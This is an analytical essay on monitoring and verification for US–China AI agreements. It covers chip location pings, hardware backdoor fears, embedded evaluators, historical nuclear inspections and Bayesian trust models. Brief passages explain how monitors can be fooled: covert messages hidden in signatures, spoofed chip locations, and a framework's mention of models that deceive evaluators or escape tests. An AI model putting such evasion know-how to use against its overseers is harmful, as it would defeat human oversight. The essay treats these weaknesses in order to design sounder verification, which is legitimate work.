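On 10 June 2025, before the first bombs fell, Iranian news agencies quoted intelligence officials who claimed that the IAEA had given Israel confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists whom Israeli agents later killed. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported the claim and quoted a Russian analyst who thought Iran was using the agency to put pressure on Israel. The following month, an Iranian member of parliament said that inspectors had hidden spy chips in their shoes, according to the Lebanese site Tayyar.

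The most specific accusation comes from Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy organisation. In Sputnik Türkiye's *İran'dan IAEA'ya suçlama* (2025), he says that the first site Israel hit made fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and that only the IAEA had information about it. Israel supposedly struck the test room the agency had helped to set up. Even if all this is accurate, it doesn't show who told Israel. Iranians built and staffed the plant, and Israel has often had agents inside Iran's nuclear programme. According to Vestnik Kavkaza, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi was more careful, saying that many people in Iran believed the inspections had led to the attacks.

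No independent investigation has publicly confirmed any of these claims. The member of parliament also said that Iran's confidential reports used to appear in American and Israeli newspapers before the agency had discussed them. This smaller complaint is easier to accept, because journalists do obtain the IAEA's confidential reports, including the one behind the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency circulates such reports to its member states, and any of them could be the source. But a leaked summary for diplomats is much less specific than the location of a particular room.

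The consequences for verification are well documented. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation, and inspectors have had very limited access since, according to cash.ch's *Iran kritisiert Internationale Atomenergiebehörde scharf*. They have not visited the bombed sites. They last saw Iran's highly enriched uranium, about 440 kilograms, on 10 June 2025. They were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where it is. (It could hardly have given Israel the plant's location.)

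In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president threatened further attacks. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep what it knew confidential. A government that expects more bombing has a reason to keep inspectors away from what is left of its nuclear programme, whether or not those inspectors ever helped an enemy, though Iran may also have something to hide.

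### AI signal by signal

For AI, the military value of an inspection depends on how much it adds to what a rival can already find out. The ratings in this table are judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Signal | Value for checking compliance | Value to an attacker or competitor | Can outsiders already obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site location | High for a limit on building; low for a rule about use | High for an attacker, low for a competitor | Usually for very large sites; often not for small or hidden ones |
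| Chip numbers | High for a cap on compute; low for a rule about training | Moderate; a national total shows strength or shortage | Roughly for known sites; badly for whole countries |
| Power use | Moderate; helps to confirm chip numbers and declared work | Low for monthly totals; high for very detailed readings | Capacity, yes; actual use from hour to hour, rarely |
| Outages | Moderate; an operator could claim that busy chips were broken | High for an attacker if the records give causes | Only large ones that customers notice |
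| Timing of training runs | High for a rule on declaring or limiting runs | Moderate; helps a rival predict releases or time sabotage | Rarely, unless the developer announces it |
| Model capabilities | High for a limit on what models can do; low for a cap on compute | High, especially for unreleased models | Mostly for published weights; partly for closed models; hardly at all for unreleased ones |

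Site locations and chip numbers look safest to share because satellites and public records have already exposed so much, but this is truer of a single large site than of a whole country. Published estimates of China's compute range from under 3 million H100-equivalents to 4.6 million. If the true figure were 2 million, a full inventory would show Washington that its export controls were working better than it thought, and might encourage it to tighten them. China would then be in the same position as Britain in 1932, protected only as long as others didn't know how little it had. China might also want to hide a figure much higher than the estimates.

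Outages receive less attention than they should. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s reports that 5% of them are out of order. If those 5,000 chips were really working at 40% of their top speed, they could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in less than a week. So a monitor has to know which chips are supposedly off and be able to confirm it, but doesn't have to know why they are off. A log showing that half the site stops whenever one cooling plant fails would greatly help someone plan an attack. Daley's article in War on the Rocks suggests that patterns of outages could also reveal how reliable a whole country's computing is. The operator could reduce both risks by reporting only how many chips are off and letting inspectors check a random few.

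Knowing when a rival is training a model is useful to a competitor that wants to release its own model sooner. It is of limited use to a saboteur because developers save copies of a model throughout a training run. An attack on day 59 of a 60-day run would destroy the developer's chips, but the developer could recover most of the 59 days of work if it had a recent copy in another city.

Information about capabilities is the hardest to share. An inspector who tests whether an unreleased model can hack computer systems learns what the rival's intelligence services may soon be able to do. Pass-or-fail results would hide the details, but a single "fail" on a cyberattack test might be the most valuable fact the inspection reveals.

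### Attacks on data centres and spying inside them

Data centres are now military targets. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes the 1 March 2026 attacks on Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of its size. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another came down near a third site, in Bahrain.

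In September, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the Amazon sites were still offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

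Nobody has shown how Iran found the buildings, but it didn't need a treaty inspector to do so. An IT professor quoted in WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) said such sites are massive and hard to hide. This case supports both parts of the table's first row, that location is valuable to an attacker and that an attacker can usually find it without help.

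The strikes also suggest how an inspector's knowledge could help an attacker. Amazon divides its Emirates region into three zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can survive the loss of one, but the drones knocked out two. An attacker who knew which buildings belonged to which zone could plan to do this. Amazon doesn't usually say how many data centres it has, though an inspector who counted chips and traced power lines would soon work out much of the layout. Iran may have already known the layout, or it may have knocked out two zones by chance.

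Iran's stated reason was that Amazon's Bahrain site did work for the American military. Amazon wouldn't comment. An Air Force contractor said classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States, but that some contractors' data might have been affected. If Iran was wrong about the site, better information might have protected it. An inspection that established what the computers were doing could help an attacker choose a target, but it could also persuade the attacker to spare a harmless building.

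These were general cloud sites, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training a leading AI model in them. The attacks show that a state will bomb data centres in a war it is already fighting, but they are weaker evidence about whether one would start a war over a training run.

In the best-documented recent espionage case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets to benefit China. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that makes large numbers of them work together. An inspector checking a training run might see some of the same information, though in much less detail than an engineer would. The immediate benefit of the files would have been commercial, but they could have military value later if they helped China train better models for its armed forces.

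### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The worst leak from an AI inspection would be much worse than the worst leak from the INF sensor, because anyone who copies a trained AI model has a working system. An inspector at a missile factory could at most remember something about how the factory made a missile, and turning that knowledge into a weapon would take years.

It also makes a sensor like that harder to design. The American engineers needed to measure one physical difference between two missiles, and Moscow couldn't quickly change the dimensions of the SS-20. A developer can rewrite a training program in an afternoon, so a test that separates permitted from forbidden work today may miss a new method next month, and the monitor will ask to inspect more closely.

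AI is easier in another respect, because many of its secrets age quickly. The position of a missile silo or an underground enrichment plant can stay useful to an enemy for decades. If Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a training method that an inspector saw a year ago may already be common knowledge. Delayed disclosure would therefore protect training methods fairly well, though it would not protect the location of a substation.

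Nuclear inspectors have also mostly dealt with governments. In the United States, the secrets in an AI data centre belong largely to companies, which may worry more about commercial rivals than foreign militaries. An American company could therefore oppose inspections even if the Pentagon thought them harmless.

### Findings that would change the assessment

On present evidence, a rival would gain little from inspections that only confirmed the size of large, known data centres, but could gain much more from checks on training runs or unreleased models. Both judgements call for some caution, because the historical cases include several examples of governments refusing inspectors but only one of a government clearly exploiting them.

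Proof that Israel chose targets with information from the IAEA would make a new AI agency's promise of confidentiality much less credible. UNSCOM was a temporary body that borrowed equipment from spies, and a careful designer could avoid its mistakes, but many proposals for AI take the IAEA, a permanent agency, as their model. Evidence that Israel relied entirely on its own agents and satellites would weaken Iran's accusation, though it might not persuade Iran.

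It would also help to know how Iran chose the Amazon buildings. If it used public maps and satellite pictures, hiding locations from inspectors protects very little. If it needed an insider to explain the zones, a data centre's layout deserves much stronger protection than its address.

The most useful missing evidence could come from an experiment at an AI laboratory. The laboratory would give one group of analysts a year of the records that a treaty would require, along with everything public about the company, and give a second group only the public material. Both groups would try to work out when the next large training run would start, which equipment failures would stop it, and how the laboratory trained its models. If the first group did no better than the second, Daley's worry about what a rival could infer would look exaggerated. If the first group could identify the week the run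 would start and the cooling plant whose failure would stop it, governments would have good reason to refuse even a very modest set of declarations.

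## Whether states will accept monitoring tools made by a rival

A laboratory running that experiment could trust its own recording equipment. Under a treaty, at least one government would wonder whether the equipment's builder had hidden something in it.

A monitoring device has to satisfy two governments with opposite fears. The monitoring state needs to know that the device reports accurately, even though it is in a building the other side controls. Arms-control engineers call this authentication. The monitored state needs demonstrable control over what the device collects, and assurance that the device can't shut down the machines around it.

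A monitoring device is hard for both states to trust because whoever was last alone with it could have altered it. If American engineers bring a sealed box to a Chinese data centre and refuse to open it, China can't tell what the box does. If Chinese engineers take it away for a week to examine it, the Americans can't be sure they got the same box back.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 20% chance that China has broken an agreement, and a working monitoring device would miss one violation in ten. If the United States fully trusts the device, a clean result lowers its estimate to about 2%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that China, if cheating, has rigged the device, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 12%. China, for its part, worries that the same device might leak some secrets or, worse, contain a hidden switch that could disable its data centres at the start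 of a war.

### Why the problem is worse for China

During the Cold War, each superpower built its own missiles and could also build instruments to check the other's. The ability to make AI chips is much less evenly distributed. American companies design most of the leading chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. Much of the chipmaking equipment comes from American allies. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) lists ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron among the toolmakers that new American export limits would affect.

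If negotiators put the monitoring feature inside an American chip, China would have doubts about it in both countries. In Chinese data centres, it would worry that the chips did more than the two sides had agreed. In American data centres, China would be the monitor and would have to trust reports from chips that its rival's industry had designed. The United States would face similar doubts only where Chinese data centres used Chinese chips, which the Institute for Progress expects to provide only about a third of the compute available to China in 2027.

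Nvidia is not part of the US government, and it would lose customers worldwide if someone found a secret switch in its products. But Congress can require Nvidia by law to build such features into its chips. A bill to do this started a dispute with China before either chamber had passed it.

### The H20 dispute

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The bill is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. The version on Congress.wiki gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips, while an August text filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year.

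A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal, or ping, from a trusted server. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it, so it can't be in China. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could still put it in another machine near the server and have that machine answer instead.

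The Chinese government objected while the bill was still in committee, focusing on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China in late 2023 to comply with American export limits. 德正 (2025), writing for the German broadcaster DW, reports that the H20 has 15% to 30% of the H100's performance but brought in 80% of Nvidia's revenue in China. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

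On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain the risk of "backdoors", hidden ways into a chip, and to submit proof. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, mentioned the American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) connects the summons with Foster's bill and with the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration had released the week before.

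Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors (Fortune, 2025). Its security chief, David Reber, gave a longer answer in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which had appeared by 6 August. Reber agreed that a built-in switch would be dangerous and called it a gift to hackers. His example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It gave the government a way to read the messages it encrypted, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber did not object to optional software that the customer controlled, such as a tool for finding a lost phone.

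This denial was probably true, but Nvidia had no practical way to show that none of the billions of transistors in an H20 did anything secret. Chinese officials also worried about what Congress might make the company do later.

### What Chinese buyers did

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government and national security work.

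In January 2026 the Chinese government relaxed its position and allowed three of the country's largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Washington Examiner. Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Nvidia told American regulators in August that it had sold only a small quantity to China because the Chinese government restricted sales, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*. By November Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

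China had other reasons to discourage these purchases. Its own chipmakers benefit when its companies avoid Nvidia, and complaining about backdoors may have helped it in trade talks. If officials had thought every American chip was dangerous, they probably would not have let three large companies buy H200s. But we would expect a government that took the risk seriously to give a stronger warning about government work, as China did, because the failure of a military planning system could lead to defeat in battle, which is far worse than the nuisance of losing a chatbot.

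The United States is equally wary of Chinese equipment. In November 2022, its communications regulator stopped approving new devices from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE on national security grounds.

### From optional software to an export condition

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software, later called Fleet Intelligence, for managing large numbers of chips. The company repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. According to Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (2025), the software could work out which country a chip was in from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers.

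The part of Nvidia Fleet Intelligence that customers install on their own servers is open source, so they can read its code. It sends their data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The data can include how busy the chips are and whether the connections between them are working, neither of which is needed to check location. A customer can review all this and decide whether the service is worth it, but a rival government might see the extra data as the beginnings of the collateral inference that Daley warned about.

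On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its location verification tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that rent AI chips to others) outside the United States (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The neoclouds will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips to American export officials. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the first group at Colossus 2.

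Nvidia gave no date for the requirement and didn't say what would happen to companies that refused. Voltgrid News reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The checks also can't show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary might fake a location.

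Some foreign customers will accept an American monitoring tool if it gets them chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a base in Malaysia. He said his company would install Nvidia's tool if that helped customers get approval. Under the Commerce Department's November rules, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. China's foreign ministry called those rules "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

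A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In the same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that he had nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't comment.

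The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill. As of 11 November, the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package. The bill would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventories, so companies might be able to rely partly on physical checks.

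Americans disagree about the risk the Chinese regulator raised. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that location checks could create new weaknesses in American chips, while the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that pings protect privacy and don't allow government surveillance.

The H20 dispute shows that China distrusts a rival's tracking tools, but not that it would refuse every monitoring device under a treaty. The American rules would track chips to keep them away from China and would give China nothing in return. China might judge a device differently if Chinese engineers had helped design it and American data centres used it too.

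### Evaluators inside laboratories

Monitoring can also be done by people. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories. As the China analyst Poe Zhao described the plan to The Indian Express, the evaluators would have the same access as employees while a model was in training. If the model showed certain dangerous abilities, the developer would have to pass a checkpoint.

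The evaluators' credibility depends largely on who appoints them. An evaluator chosen and paid by Anthropic might hesitate to delay a profitable model. One appointed by the US government would be less dependent on Anthropic but no more credible to the Chinese government. As Zhao describes it, the proposal covers the oversight of American laboratories and doesn't give foreign governments the right to appoint an evaluator or read the findings.

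The two governments could instead appoint a mixed team of American and Chinese evaluators. But the United States seems unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator an employee's access to Anthropic when its Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from one of the company's models this year. Linwei Ding used that kind of access to steal from Google. Beijing would have the same worry about an American inside DeepSeek. Neither government could inspect an evaluator, as it might a device, to find out what else the person is doing.

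States have often objected to particular inspectors. Iraq expelled the American members of the UN's inspection teams in November 1997, and the UN then withdrew most of the others until Iraq let the Americans return. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. A right to reject evaluators would make a mixed team easier to accept, but a government could also use it to keep out the people most likely to notice a violation.

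Evaluators from a country that both sides trusted, perhaps Singapore, could avoid some of this. They could give both governments the same short report, such as whether the model had passed an agreed checkpoint. China would still have to believe that the laboratory had shown the evaluators its most capable model, and that the evaluators had the experience to recognise a problem.

### Chinese rules and scholars

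China's rules give regulators considerable power over AI companies but give outside evaluators no continuing role during training. The binding rules for generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then inspect the training data and algorithms, and some checks happen before launch. The rules might not cover a company that trained a powerful model only for its own use.

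Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, mentions models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. The framework is only guidance, and Zhao says it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right of access.

The Chinese government takes many of the same dangers seriously but has so far left the checking to its own regulators and companies. It also has a reason to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal, because his essay combined slower development with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. When Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about it on 14 September, the spokesman criticised "threat narratives" and confrontation but didn't take a position on embedded evaluators.

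Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who thinks cryptography could prove compliance, makes a similar complaint about American safety testing. American institutions largely write the standards that American companies must meet, and Dong argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" have also become tools of industrial policy. In Dong's view, Beijing can't separate evaluations built on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Dong also accepts that a Chinese promise without outside checks won't reassure Washington.

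Dong still supports verification, but wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and says it must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". A government could then repeat the tests itself instead of trusting an evaluator. But it would need access to the model, and Chinese testers mostly lack access to American models.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih et al.), written by Chinese, American and European researchers, also favours joint work. It calls for researchers to turn broad aims into specific claims that can be checked, and to develop the methods through research that both countries trust. Neither Dong nor the Chinese researchers speak for a government, but their views suggest that at least some Chinese experts would consider foreign checks if China helped design them.

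### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union tried accepting each other's monitoring tools for nuclear tests in 1988. They had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. This was hard to check with seismographs because shock waves travelled better through the rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the rock in Nevada. An analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate the size of Soviet explosions.

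The Reagan administration wanted to measure the size of nuclear explosions with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians would lower a cable into a hole drilled roughly ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave would crush the cable from the bottom upwards. Electrical pulses would measure how quickly the cable shortened, and technicians would use that rate to calculate the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred seismographs, which could be placed much further away.

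The visitors needed to know that their hosts hadn't tampered with the CORRTEX cable. The hosts worried that the cable might also pick up signals from the first instants of the explosion, which could reveal something about the bomb's design. Special electronics could block those early signals.

On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada with their own equipment. On 14 September, an American team measured a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan. The host also took measurements each time, so the two sides could compare results from different instruments.

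The experiment showed that each government would let the other's scientists place instruments beside one of its bombs, and that the measurements would be useful. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed such measurements at larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December. The visiting team had to bring two identical sets of equipment. The hosts chose which set the visitors would use and could examine the other.

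The experiment showed less about how the arrangement would work between governments that expected cheating. Both sides had chosen the dates and places in advance, and each wanted the experiment to succeed. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, before the treaty came into force, so American teams never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules. Many seismologists also thought seismographs would have been good enough once analysts corrected for the rock.

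The experiment also used unusually simple technology. A cable and a timer measured a single number, and Soviet scientists had a similar method of their own. An AI chip, by contrast, has billions of parts, and China can't yet make one as good as Nvidia's best. The experiment is therefore a better model for a simple device attached to a data centre than for a monitoring feature inside the chips.

### Publishing the design

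Joint design would let each side object to a feature before anyone built it. American and Chinese engineers could agree on what a device should measure, choose the parts together and try to break each other's prototypes. Their governments would have to let them share what they knew about secure hardware, and American export rules might restrict this. Each side might also keep its best attack secret in case it needed it later.

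Publishing the design would let other countries' experts look for faults, but Britain's experience with Huawei shows the limits of such inspection. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where British security staff could read the source code of its telecoms equipment. By 2018 officials were warning that they couldn't confirm British networks were running the code they had read, because Huawei's process for turning it into working software didn't give consistent results. In 2019 they said they could offer only limited assurance, though they blamed poor engineering rather than the Chinese state. In 2020 the British government ordered Huawei's equipment removed from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027, after American sanctions had made its chip supply harder to check.

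Engineers can avoid the particular problem at Banbury by making sure that the same code always produces exactly the same program, whoever compiles it. Hardware is harder to check because a factory can add something that isn't in the published design.

### Choosing devices at random

The monitored state can look for such additions by dismantling some of the devices. Suppose American engineers deliver 100 monitoring boxes, and Chinese engineers choose 20 at random to take apart. If the Americans have rigged ten, the chance of finding at least one is about 90%, provided the inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. If the Americans have rigged only one, the chance is 20%. To have a 95% chance of finding a single rigged box, China would have to destroy 95 of them.

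Random choice therefore protects well against a plan that needs many rigged devices, such as one to shut down every data centre in China. It is much weaker against a single listening device in the right building. The risk of discovery might still deter the Americans, since the discovery of even one rigged device could end the agreement.

The Americans have to know that nobody altered the remaining 80 boxes after the random selection. Both teams could stay with the boxes until they had installed and sealed them together. Random selection is also more affordable with simple boxes than with AI chips, and engineers can examine a simple box much more thoroughly than a chip.

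### Keeping monitors outside the chip

A monitoring device outside the chip can't easily switch the chip off. It could receive a copy of the network traffic through a one-way optical link, so it couldn't send commands back. It could also use older components, which Chinese factories make in large numbers. China would then no longer depend on American companies or their suppliers for the monitoring equipment, although it would still depend on them for many of the AI chips.

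The device still has to report its results. It could send each report in plain text with a digital signature, a code that shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. The monitored state could read everything that left the building but couldn't forge a report.

A dishonest monitoring device can hide a secret message in the digital signatures on its reports. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, found this problem while working on arms control in the late 1970s. Some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same report, so the device could keep generating them until the last eight bits matched part of the hidden message, which would take about 256 attempts. A device that sent one report a minute could leak roughly 1,400 characters a day. Engineers who know about the danger can prevent it by choosing a method that allows only one valid signature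 for each report.

The two governments could also install one device each at the same point, as the hosts and visitors did with their instruments in 1988. Each government would trust its own device, and if their readings differed, both would know that something was wrong but not which device was at fault. The monitored state would also still have a rival's device reading traffic inside its data centre.

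External devices can also miss forbidden computation because they monitor only the traffic that passes through them. An operator might disguise that traffic or keep the work within a small group of chips. China would be more likely to accept a monitor outside the chip, but American inspectors might then ask to spend more time in the building.

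## Whether monitoring makes rivals trust each other more

If the two governments agreed on a monitoring device and it found no violations by either for five years, each would be more confident that the other had complied, but might not trust the other any more than before.

When Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, he quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, point out that the proverb leaves open how trust and verification are connected. Many officials have said that inspections build trust. In The Moscow Times (2012), the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency credited years of later work on dismantling weapons to a "growing trust" that began with the INF inspections.

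Others think that monitoring only replaces trust. US Secretary of State John Kerry defended the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran by saying that no sentence in it depended on promises or trust. On this view, a government that demands more inspections is showing how little it trusts the other side. Wheeler and colleagues argue instead that a government will admit intrusive inspectors only if it already trusts its rival somewhat not to exploit the inspections, and that admitting them can then build more trust.

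Unequal monitoring might also damage trust. In 2022 Russia suspended inspections under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. According to an opinion article in ScheerPost (2022), Russia complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian sites while denying Russian inspectors access to American ones.

### What accepting an inspection can signal

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks to cooperate. Because any state can make a promise without risking anything, a concession is more convincing than a promise if it carries a risk that a state with bad intentions would find too great.

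In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) turned Kydd's model into a two-player game. A benign player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner, while a hostile player prefers exploitation. Each player knows its own type but not its partner's.

| Outcome for the player | Benign player receives | Hostile player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
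| It defects and its partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| It cooperates and its partner defects | $0 | $0 |

In a single round, a benign player should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to be benign. Kydd adds an earlier round, with the same payoffs multiplied by a number α, so that the players can learn about each other.

Suppose each player initially thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. A hostile player that pretends to be benign in the first round gives up α/3 dollars, whatever its partner does. It then has a one-in-three chance of fooling a benign partner in the second round, which would earn it an extra 67 cents. The average gain from pretending is about 22 cents, which exceeds the loss only if α is below about 0.67.

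A benign player also risks α/3 by cooperating first, but it gains more if its partner turns out to be benign. It should take the risk if α is at most 2. When α is between 0.67 and 2, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so a player that sees its partner cooperate can be sure the partner is benign.

Accepting an inspection could work in the same way, but an inspection is informative only if it exposes something valuable but not vital. If China opened a commercial data centre that satellites had already measured, rivals would learn almost nothing about its intentions, because a hostile government would lose little by doing the same. If the United States demanded access to the machines on which a Chinese laboratory trained its best models, a refusal would also reveal almost nothing, because even a benign government might refuse.

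This middle range narrows as trust falls. With the payoffs in the table and a starting trust of 10%, α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25. Two very suspicious governments could still reassure each other in theory, but they would have to choose their first step very precisely without knowing the other side's payoffs.

A rival also learns little about a government's intentions from its acceptance of an inspection if the government had no real choice. Some historians think the Soviet economy was so weak by the mid-1980s that any leader would have made Gorbachev's concessions. If they are right, American officials could have learned from those concessions that the Soviet Union was short of money, but not that its intentions were benign.

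Complying under very tight monitoring is similarly weak evidence that a rival is benign. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is hostile. A benign rival always complies, while a hostile one cheats 70% of the time if monitors would catch half of all violations and 5% of the time if they would catch 95%.

| After one clean report | Loose monitoring | Tight monitoring |
|---|---|---|
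| Belief that the rival complied | 79% | 99.9% |
| Belief that the rival is benign | 61% | 51% |

The state that monitors tightly is almost certain that its rival has complied, but it has learned almost nothing about why. This supports Kerry's description of verification. The state that monitors loosely learns more about its rival's intentions, because a hostile rival would probably have cheated when it had the chance.

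### A laboratory test of reassurance

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. A computer paired them at random and told each player their own type and the probability that a partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The players played the two rounds for money. Between the rounds, they guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right. The experiment produced 8,046 observations.

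Players behaved roughly as Kydd would expect. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in it were benign, compared with nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

But they cooperated much less often than the model predicted. When players started with a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Low initial trust was therefore a serious obstacle in the laboratory, although Kydd had argued that benign states could reassure each other however low their initial trust.

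Students playing a two-round game for a dollar are a poor substitute for a government deciding whether to admit inspectors. Governments have advisers, more time and many more rounds. But Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and each student knew exactly what a hostile partner stood to gain, which real governments would have to guess.

### When one side is better assured than the other

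Suppose two states each think the other is 60% likely to comply with an AI agreement, and neither state's monitoring ever gives a false alarm. One state would catch 90% of violations and the other 50%. After a clean report, Bayes's rule gives the better monitor a confidence of

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 94%,

and the weaker monitor a confidence of

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%.

Whether this is enough depends on what each state would lose if it were wrong. Suppose that staying in the agreement, rather than leaving, is worth 1 to a state if its rival is complying.

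| Loss from staying if the rival is cheating | Confidence needed to stay | Better monitor (94%) | Weaker monitor (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | Stays | Stays |
| 4 | 80% | Stays | Leaves |
| 20 | 95% | Leaves | Leaves |

In the middle row, the agreement collapses even if both states have complied, because the weaker monitor can't tell that its rival has. The better monitor may be baffled, or may suspect that its rival was planning to cheat. It could have prevented the collapse with fairly little help. If it had helped its rival catch 63% of violations instead of 50%, the rival's confidence would have reached 80%.

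The weaker monitor's confidence can also grow over time. A second clean report would raise it to about 86% if the chance of missing a violation were independent each time. The chances would not be independent if the monitor's satellites kept missing the same underground building.

Unequal monitoring is better than none in this example. Without reports, both states' confidence would stay at 60%, and neither would remain in the agreement in any of the three rows. With reports, the weaker monitor's confidence rises by 15 points, so the inequality alone does no harm.

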